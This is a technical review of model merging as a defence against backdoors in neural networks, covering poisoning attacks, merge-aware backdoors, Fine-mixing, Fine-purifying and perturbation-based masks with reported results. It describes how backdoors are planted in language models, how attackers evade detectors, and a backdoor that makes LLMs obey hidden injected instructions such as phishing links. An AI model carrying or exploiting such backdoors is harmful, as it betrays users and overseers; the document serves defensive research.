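# Selective Model Merging as a Defence against Backdoors: Trusted Models, Clean Data and Perturbation-Based Masks

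## Backdoors, model merging and what the defender is assumed to have

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a small patch in an image. Model merging combines the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of several models with the same architecture into one model. Developers mostly use it to combine several skills without further training. In 2024 researchers proposed using it to weaken backdoors, and related defences have followed. The simplest defence averages all the models' parameters. Selective merging keeps some of the suspect model's parameters, shrinks others and replaces the rest, so it needs some indication of where the backdoor is. This can come from a model the defender trusts, a small amount of clean data, or deliberate perturbations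 of the suspect model that expose the parameters behind the backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Suppose a classifier is being trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker takes some of the positive reviews, inserts the rare word "cf" and relabels them as negative. The classifier learns to judge reviews, but it also learns to label reviews containing "cf" as negative. Triggers can be much less conspicuous. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tested five text attacks, including one that inserts the sentence "I watched this movie", one that rewrites the input in an unusual grammatical pattern and one that replaces words with synonyms.

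In weight poisoning, the attacker edits a trained model's parameters instead of tampering with its training data, then publishes the model. The backdoor can persist even after another user fine-tunes the model on clean data.

How much an attacker can do depends on their access. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that grade other models' answers and describes three ways to attack them: planting text on websites that a developer will later crawl, working as a dishonest annotator, and getting a victim to download poisoned weights. An attacker who had full control of the training data and poisoned a tenth of it raised their own model's average grade from about 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

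An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

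Adding more clean training data does not reliably remove the effect of poisoned examples either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that do little or nothing alone but implant a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. A possible reason is that a model trained only on poisoned examples learns to associate the odd behaviour with the whole task, whereas the contrast with clean examples teaches it to associate the behaviour with the trigger. This finding is about diluting training data and does not carry over to merging, which dilutes weights and has different results.

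A downloaded model can carry a backdoor and still score well on ordinary tests because they contain no triggers. Arora and colleagues' backdoored film-review classifiers labelled 92.4% of clean reviews correctly, on average, and gave the attacker's label to 95.0% of the triggered ones.

Those two figures are the standard measures in this field. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants, so lower is safer. Researchers adapt these definitions for models that write text. For a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, Souly and colleagues measured ASR as the share of triggered outputs that changed language, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English.

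The ASR of a clean model is often a better benchmark than zero, because some of a clean classifier's mistakes happen to produce the label the attacker wants. A defence can do little more than bring ASR down to that level. Arora and colleagues measured an ASR of 18.4% on triggered film reviews for a model trained without poisoned data, and 42.4% on a dataset of offensive tweets.

### Task vectors and the merging formula

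Most merging methods start from a base model, the pre-trained model from which people fine-tuned all the others. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the idea that now organises the subject. Subtract the base model's parameters from those of a fine-tuned model, one by one, and the differences form a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Adding τ back to the base gives the fine-tuned model again. Adding several task vectors to the same base gives a merged model:

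θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ is a merging coefficient, the weight given to one model's task vector. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying values on held-out data. With image classifiers, summing two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and summing all eight they studied kept 91.2%.

If every coefficient is 1/n, the base cancels out, because the base plus the average of (θᵢ − θ_base) is the average of the θᵢ. This is weight averaging (WAG), which can be done without access to the base.

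Backdoors can be described with the same task-vector arithmetic. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, write the attacker's task vector as the sum of a useful change that makes the model good at its task and a backdoor change that makes it respond to the trigger. The merging coefficient multiplies both. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolated the backdoor change by fine-tuning one copy of a model on poisoned data and another on clean data, then subtracting the clean copy from the poisoned one. When they added growing multiples of the difference to the clean copy, its accuracy barely changed but its ASR rose steeply. The hope behind merging as a defence is that this also works in reverse, so that a moderate cut in the backdoor change might disable the trigger with little loss of accuracy. A real defender cannot do this subtraction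 because they don't have the clean copy.

### A three-parameter example

A toy model has three parameters, A, B and C, each equal to 1.0 in the base. Fine-tuning for the task raises A by 0.6 and B by 0.4. The attacker's poison raises C by 0.8. The suspect model is therefore (1.6, 1.4, 1.8). For simplicity, usefulness is the total useful change still in place, here 1.0, and the trigger works as long as more than 0.3 of the backdoor change is left.

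If the useful change of 0.4 falls on C instead of B, C carries both kinds of change and equals 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.2.

| Treatment | Useful and backdoor changes on different parameters | Both kinds of change on C |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 1.4, 1.8): useful 1.0, backdoor 0.8 | (1.6, 1.0, 2.2): useful 1.0, backdoor 0.8 |
| Average with the base model | (1.3, 1.2, 1.4): useful 0.5, backdoor 0.4 | (1.3, 1.0, 1.6): useful 0.5, backdoor 0.4 |
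| Reset C to its base value | (1.6, 1.4, 1.0): useful 1.0, backdoor 0 | (1.6, 1.0, 1.0): useful 0.6, backdoor 0 |
| Average with two clean models for the same task | (1.6, 1.4, 1.27): useful 1.0, backdoor 0.27 | (1.6, 1.0, 1.67): useful 1.0, backdoor 0.27 |

Averaging with the base removes half of what the model had learned, and the trigger still works because 0.4 is above the threshold. Resetting C removes the backdoor whether or not the backdoor and useful changes overlap. It keeps all of the useful change when they don't overlap, but removes 0.4 of it when they do.

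The defender could instead keep only a fraction m of the change on C. (A list of such fractions, one per parameter or group of parameters and each between 0 and 1, is called a mask.) That leaves 0.8m of the backdoor and 0.6 + 0.4m of the usefulness. Reducing the backdoor to 0.3 requires an m of 0.375, which lowers usefulness to 0.75. A larger m leaves the trigger working, and a smaller one reduces accuracy further. No value of m avoids this trade-off, because the defender sees only the total change of 1.2 on C and cannot use one number to scale the backdoor and useful parts separately. Zhu and colleagues blame this entanglement in real networks for the clean accuracy that earlier defences lost when they edited parameters directly.

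The bottom row avoids the trade-off. The two partners have learned the task, so their value for C, 1.4, includes the useful change and no poison. A defender who knew that a partner was clean could copy the 1.4 and lose nothing. In an example this small, the defender could also discard the suspect model and use the partner instead. The problem is only interesting when the suspect model has something the trusted one lacks, or when nobody knows which model to trust.

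Unlike the parameters in this example, real parameters interact and do not have separate functions, so usefulness is not the sum of their individual contributions. The example shows the direction of the effects but not their size.

### Plain averaging as the baseline

Arora and colleagues designed their method for defenders who don't know which model to trust, and it is the baseline for all the selective merging methods. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four classification datasets. For each dataset, they made one clean model and five backdoored models, one per attack, with 20% of the training data poisoned. They then took the plain mean of all six. The method doesn't require the defender to identify the clean model or guess a trigger.

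| Dataset | Mean ASR before | Mean ASR after averaging | ASR of the clean model alone | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 92.4%, 92.9% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 83.5%, 84.5% |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 94.4%, 94.5% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 89.5%, 88.9% |

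The 50.5% for offensive tweets is only 8.1 percentage points above the clean model's 42.4%. Measured against the clean model in this way, averaging left a backdoor effect of between 1 and 11 percentage points, with the largest on QNLI. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Leaving the clean model out of the film-review merge made little difference, because the five backdoored models, each with a different trigger, largely cancelled one another's backdoors.

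Arora and colleagues explain this by saying that each backdoor becomes a minority in the merge. The arithmetic in the bottom row of the example above is probably a better explanation, since the models don't vote. All six models learned the same task, so their useful changes are similar and survive the averaging. Each backdoor change is in only one model, so it shrinks to a sixth of its size. If this is right, the result should depend on how many models are merged and how large the backdoor change was to begin with, and the experiments support this. With a single clean partner, ASR on film reviews stayed between 35% and 66%. When the backdoored model in such a pair had trained for nine epochs (passes through the data) and the clean one for three, one combination still had an ASR of 67.3%.

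They also replaced the plain mean with two more sophisticated merging methods. Fisher merging gives more weight to parameters that matter more for a model's task, and TIES-merging discards small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones. Mean ASR on film reviews was 23.5% with Fisher merging and 22.8% with TIES-merging, against 23.1% with the plain mean. Both methods select for task performance, with no information about where a backdoor might be, and their selection made almost no difference to the defence.

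The approach also works on larger models and text generation, though the merged model can perform worse than a clean one. Arora and colleagues took a language model that produced a malicious string on 98.5% of triggered inputs and averaged it with a clean model, which reduced the rate to 2.0%. On ordinary tasks, the merged model did better than the backdoored model but worse than the clean one. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8, the backdoored one 50.0 and the merged one 55.5. Tong and colleagues averaged two poisoned judge models with equal weights, and the attacker's share of top grades fell from 93.8% to zero while clean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. They tested on 80 prompts, so the exact figures call for some caution.

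The method requires all the models to share an architecture and perform the same task, so a sentiment classifier can only be merged with other sentiment classifiers. Arora and colleagues had no theoretical basis for deciding how many models are enough.

### Backdoors that survive the merge

The attackers in those experiments had not planned for their models to be merged. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who designs the backdoor with merging in mind. In its experiments, the attacker supplies one of six image classifiers that are then merged. All six are built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text.

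Older attacks did badly after merging, as the dilution account predicts. BadNets, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger, worked on every triggered image before merging and on 5% of them afterwards. The most successful of the older attacks worked on less than 30% after merging. Zhang and colleagues trace the drop to the merging coefficient, which scales the attacker's task vector down until the backdoor disappears.

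BadMerging, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, works whether the merging coefficient is large or small. Its attack success rate (ASR) was above 96% under all five merging methods in the main test, and the merged model's clean accuracy was 76.4% with the backdoor and 76.5% without. It could also affect tasks that other people had contributed. A poisoned model for everyday objects made the merged model classify triggered traffic signs as stop signs in 93% to 99% of cases. In another test, the most important one for the averaging defence, every model had learned the same task. As the number of clean partners grew, the older attacks gradually stopped working, but BadMerging's ASR stayed above 90%. None of the existing defences that Zhang and colleagues tried stopped it, including a detector that searches a model for hidden triggers.

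Such an attack does not need much compute. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits the attacker to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Earlier attacks were much less effective under that limit. LoBAM still exceeded 98% ASR on a standard image dataset, compared with at most 57% for the next best attack.

Inspecting each model before the merge does not guarantee protection either. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays dormant in the attacker's model until someone merges the model. To give a sense of how many people could be exposed, they note that one popular open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already has more than 160 merged derivatives on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

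Averaging is a decent defence against backdoors, but it is weak when the attacker expects it, because it shrinks every parameter change by the same factor and the attacker can plan for that. A defence that treats some parameters differently from others might be harder to plan for, but it requires some information about those parameters.

### What the defender has to work with

In the usual starting position, as Pawlak and colleagues describe it, the defender controls how the models are merged, including the coefficients, but does not know whether any model has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or what data the contributors used. Defences differ mainly in what else they assume the defender has.

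The least demanding addition is the base model, which anyone who merges fine-tuned models can normally get. The defender can use it to compute task vectors and to reset suspicious parameters to their original values. As in the example, its drawback is that it has not learned the task. Attackers can also get it, and Pawlak and colleagues regard this shared access as the root of the threat, because an attacker can study the base model for weaknesses that every model derived from it inherits. The base model may also contain a backdoor itself. Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents into the pre-training data, and restoring the original weights would not remove a backdoor planted that way.

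A clean reference model, which the defender trusts to be free of the backdoor, is more useful because its values can include the useful change. Ideally, it has been fine-tuned for the same or a similar task. Some methods instead use a proxy model, which supplies replacement parts in the same way but may not be clean. When experiments always use a partner model that happens to be clean, readers can easily miss how much trust a method requires.

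The defender may also have a clean set, a small collection of inputs, with or without labels, that the defender believes to contain no triggers. If the inputs are labelled, the defender can use them to check that a repair has not ruined clean accuracy, to fit a mask, or to train a corrective model. The defender cannot use the clean set to measure ASR, which requires triggered inputs, and steady clean accuracy is not direct evidence that the backdoor is gone.

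Perturbations computed from the suspect model are meant to fill that gap. The defender searches for small changes to the inputs, or to the network's neurons or weights, that cause the model to make errors, in the hope that they activate the same mechanism as the hidden trigger. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a paper on merging image generators, lists several earlier defences of this kind. The method is attractive because it needs no trusted model, but it depends on the perturbations resembling the trigger in their effect. Zhu and colleagues, whose defence combines such perturbations with a small dataset, warn that perturbed inputs differ substantially from triggered ones, and that a defence that simply treats them as the same can lose clean accuracy.

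## Restoring weights from a clean pre-trained model

In the three-parameter example, averaging the suspect model with its base removed half of the useful change and still left the trigger working. With a small clean dataset, the defender could remove nearly all of the backdoor and then use the data to recover the lost accuracy. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) is an early defence built on this idea. (The lead author is not the Zhang behind BadMerging.) In its setting, the defender has downloaded a copy of BERT that a stranger fine-tuned for some task. The defender wants a model for the same task, lacks the data or computing power to train one properly, and trusts the official pre-trained BERT weights to be clean.

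### Mixing, then fine-tuning

Fine-mixing has four steps:

1. Choose a reserve ratio ρ, the share of parameters to keep from the suspect model.
2. Pick that share at random and set every other parameter back to its pre-trained value.
3. Fine-tune the whole mixed model on the clean set, which had 64 examples in most of the experiments.
4. Measure clean accuracy. If it is below a chosen threshold, start again with a larger ρ.

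In symbols, with a mask m made up of zeros and ones:

θ_mixed = (1 − m) θ_base + m θ_suspect

(One sentence in the paper describes ρ the other way round, but its formula and results fit only this reading.) The search starts at ρ = 0 and stops at the first ratio that passes, so the method resets as many weights as the accuracy target allows. The defender never needs a triggered input, but Zhang and colleagues checked accuracy on a separate validation set, so 64 understates how much clean labelled data the method needs.

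A second version, which they call "Sel", keeps the parameters that moved most during fine-tuning instead of a random share.

The experiments tested both on three sentiment tasks, with seven attacks per task. The triggers were rare words such as "cf" or the sentence "I watched this 3d movie", and some attackers also edited the trigger word's internal representation directly. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), followed by clean accuracy.

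| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-mixing, "Sel" | Fine-mixing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100%, 91.7% | 100%, 91.4% | 25.4%, 89.8% | 16.6%, 89.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 100%, 93.3% | 100%, 92.6% | 23.7%, 91.6% | 17.9%, 91.6% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 100%, 95.5% | 100%, 94.7% | 23.4%, 93.8% | 12.0%, 93.6% |

The 16.6% on SST-2 is about as low as we can expect a defence to go, since Arora and colleagues measured 18.4% for a clean model on the same dataset, though with different triggers.

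Fine-tuning alone did nothing to the backdoor, probably because clean examples never activate it. In an ablation on SST-2, Zhang and colleagues tested mixing alone. They kept about 30% of the suspect model's parameters, restored the rest from the pre-trained model and skipped the fine-tuning. The backdoor was weak with or without fine-tuning, but accuracy was much lower without it, so mixing disables the backdoor and the clean data is needed to restore accuracy.

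The values that parameters are reset to also matter. Fine-pruning, an older method that sets parameters to zero before fine-tuning, still had an ASR of 100% on SST-2 when the accuracy threshold was 85%, compared with 14.9% for Fine-mixing.

The random version is barely selective, because on average it keeps the same fraction ρ of the useful change and the backdoor change. This is much like multiplying the whole task vector by ρ. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same lead author, reports nearly the same ASR with that multiplication.

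Instead of repairing the suspect model, the defender could fine-tune the clean base on the same examples. On SST-2 that gave 76.1% accuracy, against 89.5% after Fine-mixing, so the suspect model contributed a lot. The case for repair is much weaker on QNLI and QQP, two harder tasks that compare pairs of texts (in QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing). Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy threshold to 80% for these tasks, and a sentence trigger still worked on 88.7% of QQP inputs and 86.0% of QNLI inputs. Increasing the clean set to 512 examples reduced those figures to 37.8% and 21.9%. But the repaired models were then only 80.3% accurate, while clean BERT trained on the same 512 examples reached 77.2% on QQP and 75.2% on QNLI. A gain of three to five points is too small to justify keeping part of a backdoor, and most defenders would do better to throw the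 suspect model away.

### Cleaning the word embeddings

A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. A rare word's embedding is a convenient place for a backdoor triggered by that word alone. Sixty-four clean examples contain mostly common words, so fine-tuning on them barely changes the trigger's embedding.

Fine-mixing therefore treats embeddings separately, in a step called embedding purification. The defender gives each word i a score:

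‖δᵢ‖ / log(max(fᵢ, 20))

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the distance between the word's embeddings in the suspect and pre-trained models, and fᵢ is how often the word occurs in ordinary text. The reasoning is that training moves an embedding roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training data. A trigger is rare in ordinary text but common in the poisoned data, so its embedding moves much further than its ordinary frequency would predict. In one SST-2 model, the trigger word scored 0.435 and the other words below 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their pre-trained embeddings and applies the reserve ratio only to the rest of the network.

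With random mixing on SST-2, this step lowered the average ASR from 25.0% to 16.6%. ASR fell most against Embedding Poisoning, an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding, dropping from 44.6% to 14.3%.

An attacker can avoid the check by leaving the embeddings unchanged, which makes the purification score zero for every word. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, froze all the embeddings during training and still planted backdoors that worked almost every time.

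### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

The "Sel" version sensibly keeps the parameters that moved most, because they are likely to matter most to the task. Results on SST-2 seem to support this, since "Sel" worked best there when it kept about 2% of the parameters, while the random version needed about 20%. But the attacker's poison also moves parameters, so "Sel" may keep some of those too.

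In the three-parameter example, fine-tuning raised A by 0.6 and B by 0.4, and poisoning raised C by 0.8. Keeping only the two largest changes would preserve the whole backdoor and lose B, while resetting only the largest would remove the backdoor and keep both A and B. If the attacker instead spreads the same 0.8 over eight other parameters, 0.1 on each, the results reverse. Keeping the two largest changes then removes the backdoor and preserves A and B, while resetting the largest loses A and leaves the backdoor intact. The right rule therefore depends on how concentrated the backdoor is, which the attacker controls.

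The experiments show the same dependence. "Sel" left the ASR of Embedding Poisoning at 100% when embedding purification was switched off, compared with 44.6% for random selection. The attack makes a large change in one place, and "Sel" keeps large changes. "Sel" did better than random selection against two attacks that first overwrite the trigger's embedding with those of sentiment words and then train the model. Its ASRs were 5.0% and 3.8%, compared with 11.7% and 10.4% for random selection.

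Zhang and colleagues suggest that "Sel" did worse on average because it works only within a narrow range of reserve ratios, which a search can easily miss. "Sel" was also easier to attack deliberately. They trained a backdoor with a heavy penalty on changes to the trigger word's embedding, to hide the backdoor from embedding purification. ASR on SST-2 was 59.5% after "Sel" and 21.9% after random mixing. An attacker can't anticipate a random choice in the same way, but can still make the backdoor strong enough to survive being scaled down.

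More recent work gives further reasons not to rely on the size of weight changes. Khilar took two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base and ranked every word in each model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so much of what raw size measures comes from the base model rather than from what either model learned. Khilar also tried using the size of weight changes to decide which layers to inspect for a trigger. Attackers defeated this rule by adding noise of the same size as a normal clean change, with no loss of attack success.

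An even simpler trick is to shuffle a layer's hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* points out that this makes the weight difference large everywhere without changing the model's behaviour.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that the change made by fine-tuning can then be lost among the other changes. Mixing in base values would also fail, because the defender would be combining units that no longer correspond.

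### Fine-purifying: comparing each change with what clean data predicts

The 2023 follow-up, Fine-purifying, measures each parameter's change against the change that clean training would be expected to cause. The defender starts with δᵢ, the difference between the suspect and pre-trained values of parameter i, which is how far it drifted during the attacker's fine-tuning. The defender then uses the clean set to estimate Hᵢ, the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the model's error responds to that parameter. (The estimate is an average of squared gradients.) The score is:

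rᵢ = δᵢ² / Hᵢ

The theory behind it treats fine-tuning as diffusion, a random drift caused by training on small batches. Under that assumption, a parameter's expected squared drift is proportional to the curvature on the training data. If the data was clean, rᵢ should be similar for most parameters. If poisoned examples greatly changed a parameter that matters little for clean ones, its rᵢ will be unusually large.

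The defender turns the score into pᵢ, the estimated probability that the parameter is clean, and keeps that fraction of its change:

θ_purified,i = θ_base,i + pᵢδᵢ

pᵢ = ℓᵢ / (1 + ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · √(k_P / k_C) · exp[−(rᵢ / 2)(1/k_C − 1/k_P)]

The reserve ratio ρ is now the defender's prior guess at the share of clean parameters. The defender treats the share ρ of parameters with the lowest scores as clean and the rest as poisoned, and uses this split to estimate k_C and k_P, the average scores of clean and poisoned parameters. The defender then briefly fine-tunes the model on the clean set.

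Selection by size would treat two parameters that each moved by 0.1 the same way, because δ² is 0.01 for both. If their curvatures are 0.01 and 0.001, however, their scores are 1 and 10. With ρ = 0.5, k_C = 1 and k_P = 100, the defender keeps 86% of the first change and 7% of the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with four classification tasks and just eight clean examples per class. They also swapped in other ways of scoring the parameters:

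| What decides how much of each change to keep | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 98.8% |
| Random choice (Fine-mixing) | 36.5% |
| The same fraction for every parameter | 35.9% |
| Size of change only, resetting the largest | 38.1% |
| Curvature only | 63.3% |
| Size of change relative to curvature (Fine-purifying) | 23.6% |

Resetting the weights that changed most, the reverse of "Sel", also did no better than random selection. The size of a change was useful only when combined with curvature. Fine-purifying had a lower ASR than Fine-mixing in 13 of the 16 combinations of task, model and attack, but its highest ASR was still 61.0%, for a trigger word on QQP.

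Fine-purifying's advantage over Fine-mixing may depend on having very little clean data. With 64 examples on IMDB, a trigger word worked on 12.4% of inputs after Fine-purifying and 13.0% after Fine-mixing. A trigger sentence worked on 11.9% and 15.4%, respectively.

Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2%, partly because Zhang and colleagues allowed each defence to lose up to five points on single texts and ten on pairs. The method also assumes that each parameter is either clean or poisoned, so the trade-off described earlier arises wherever one parameter carries both clean and poisoned changes.

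Fine-purifying remained effective against three attacks that try to keep weight changes small or limit their side effects, with ASRs between 14.7% and 27.0%. None of these attacks targeted the score rᵢ, which would be a harder test. Khilar ran such a test on a different weight-based score, which was meant to identify the trigger word. Penalising that score in the attacker's training objective defeated the detector, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. An attacker could presumably try this with rᵢ, since estimating curvature takes only some clean data.

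### Larger models and the need for a clean base

These results from 2022 and 2023 come from small language models that sort text into a few categories. Results were discouraging when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, applied Fine-mixing to three larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor makes a model obey instructions hidden in a document, such as a web page, when the trigger surrounds those instructions. After the defence, the models still followed a hidden instruction to write an advertisement in 50.2% of cases for Llama3-8B, 90.6% for Mistral-7B and 92.4% for Qwen2-7B. They followed an instruction to output a phishing link less often, in 0%, 36.6% and 71.0% of cases respectively. The researchers describe keeping the parameters closest to the clean model rather than a random share, so they did not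 directly test the version that did best in 2022.

Restoring the weights that reveal a backdoor's trigger may not remove the backdoor. Khilar, working with models of up to half a billion parameters, could often identify the trigger from changes in the early layers. After Khilar reset all the weights used to identify it to their base values, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 97%.

Both defences also need clean pre-trained weights, though not necessarily the exact version the attacker started from. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original BERT with a finance-trained one, the ASR after Fine-purifying fell from 28.8% to 26.5%. When they replaced the original RoBERTa with a law-trained one, it rose from 18.4% to 27.0%. They say their method cannot remove a backdoor already present in the pre-trained weights. The parameters behind such a backdoor might hardly change in later fine-tuning,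 so they would look clean.

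## Finding backdoor weights by perturbation

Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying compare the suspect model with clean pre-trained weights. A defender without these weights can instead disturb the suspect model with an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change designed to cause as many errors as possible. If the perturbation activates the same part of the network as the trigger, the weights that respond most strongly are the ones to remove.

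Researchers developed this idea between 2021 and 2023, mostly on small image classifiers. Their methods repair a single model without merging. They need a small set of clean, labelled data but no second model, so their masks shrink weights towards zero instead of towards a trusted model's values.

The idea builds on an observation in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) that triggered inputs activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. A defender could therefore remove the neurons that are least active on clean data. But some dormant neurons are unrelated to the backdoor, and the same paper describes an attack designed to evade this defence.

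### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) looked for neurons that react strongly to perturbation. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, its bias. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and searched for the values that most increased the model's loss (its measured error) on clean images.

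They tried this on three ResNet-18 image classifiers, one clean and two backdoored, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For the same ε, the backdoored models made more errors than the clean one, and in most of those errors they gave the attacker's label, although no image contained a trigger. The extra training images that poisoning added to the attacker's class don't seem to explain this, because a clean model trained on similarly unbalanced data was about as stable as the ordinary clean model.

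A made-up neuron shows how this can happen. It has a bias of −0.6, and it outputs the sum of its weighted inputs and bias if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. On a triggered image the weighted inputs add up to 3, so the neuron outputs 2.4 and pushes the classifier towards the attacker's label. On a clean image they add up to 0.5, so the sum with the bias is −0.1 and the neuron outputs zero. If the defender multiplies the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6, the sum on the clean image becomes 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, and the neuron is active without a trigger.

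Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) learns a mask with one value per neuron by solving a min-max problem:

min over m of [ α · L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

w and b are the network's weights and biases, L is the loss on the clean set, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. The first term is the masked model's ordinary loss, and the second is its loss under the worst perturbation within the limit ε. The coefficient α sets the balance between them.

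In the example, the perturbation can raise the neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original size when the mask is 1. When the mask is 0, the weights can reach only 0.4 times their original size, so the sum is at most 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16 and the neuron stays inactive. Lowering this neuron's mask therefore reduces the second term. The first term keeps the mask high for neurons that are important for clean images.

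The algorithm alternates between the two sides of the problem:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from random perturbations and move them one step in the direction that increases the loss, staying within ±ε.
3. Move the mask one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective, keeping each value between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
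5. Set the weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero. Keep its bias, and leave all other neurons as they were.

Many networks rescale each neuron's output in a step called batch normalisation, which would cancel the perturbation. In those networks, ANP perturbs and masks the rescaling parameters instead. ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights, so a mask with one value per neuron is short enough to learn from little data.

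Wu and Wang tested ANP against six attacks on CIFAR-10. These included a fixed patch, a noise pattern blended into the whole image, triggers that vary from image to image, and two "clean-label" attacks, which leave the poisoned images correctly labelled. The table averages the results over all six. For attacks with a single target class, they left out images already in that class, so a perfect defence would have an ASR close to zero.

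| Labelled clean images | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 93.5% |
| 500 | 1.2% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 87.5% |

With 500 images, ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate reduced ASR almost as much as ANP did, to 3.0%, but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points rather than 1.5. Some backdoors depended on very few neurons. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, removing two neurons cut ASR from almost 100% to 0.4%.

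ANP is sensitive to how hard the defender searches for the worst perturbation, and a more thorough search does not always help. Against the blended pattern, with ε at 0.4, taking ten steps per search instead of one raised ASR from 0.5% to 31.3%. Wu and Wang attribute this to too many neurons becoming sensitive under a strong perturbation for the method to tell them apart. With ε at 0.1, taking ten steps instead of one lowered ASR from 65.2% to 0.9%. A defender who cannot measure ASR has no direct way to find the right strength. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack, and the value of α they chose this way also worked on other attacks.

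### Adversarial Weight Masking

*One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) identifies two situations in which ANP does badly. With only ten clean images, perturbing neurons no longer shifted predictions towards the attacker's label, so there was little to guide the mask. In small networks, removing a neuron cut off a whole channel of information, which reduced accuracy.

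Their method, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), perturbs the images instead of the neurons and gives every weight its own mask value:

min over m of [ α · L(x; m⊙θ) + β · max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m⊙θ) + γ‖m‖₁ ]

Here x is a clean image, θ is the full set of weights, and Δ is a pattern that the defender adds to every image. The three terms have different jobs:

- **α · L(x; m⊙θ)** is the masked model's loss on clean images, which protects accuracy. The default α is 0.9.
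- **β · max L(x + Δ; m⊙θ)** is the loss when the images carry the most damaging pattern the defender can find. The sum of the pattern's absolute pixel changes may not exceed a limit τ. Minimising this term lowers the weights through which the pattern acts. The default β is 0.1.
- **γ‖m‖₁** is the sum of the mask values times a very small number. It pushes each value towards zero unless the weight is useful.

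In each round, the defender starts with a blank pattern, adjusts it for several steps to increase the loss, and shrinks it if it exceeds τ. The defender then holds the pattern fixed and adjusts the mask for several steps. The final mask is soft (its values can stay fractional), so the defender does not have to choose a pruning threshold.

Chai and Chen tested both methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 against five attacks. They included images from the attacker's target class when measuring ASR, so a clean model would score about 10%, and their figures are not comparable with Wu and Wang's. Without a defence, average ASR was 99.5% and clean accuracy was 88.2%.

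| Labelled clean images | ANP: ASR, clean accuracy | AWM: ASR, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17.3%, 85.9% | 11.4%, 86.9% |
| 500 | 20.3%, 83.5% | 10.6%, 85.2% |
| 50 | 12.8%, 72.6% | 12.0%, 78.9% |
| 10 (one per class) | 36.2%, 61.9% | 9.8%, 75.1% |

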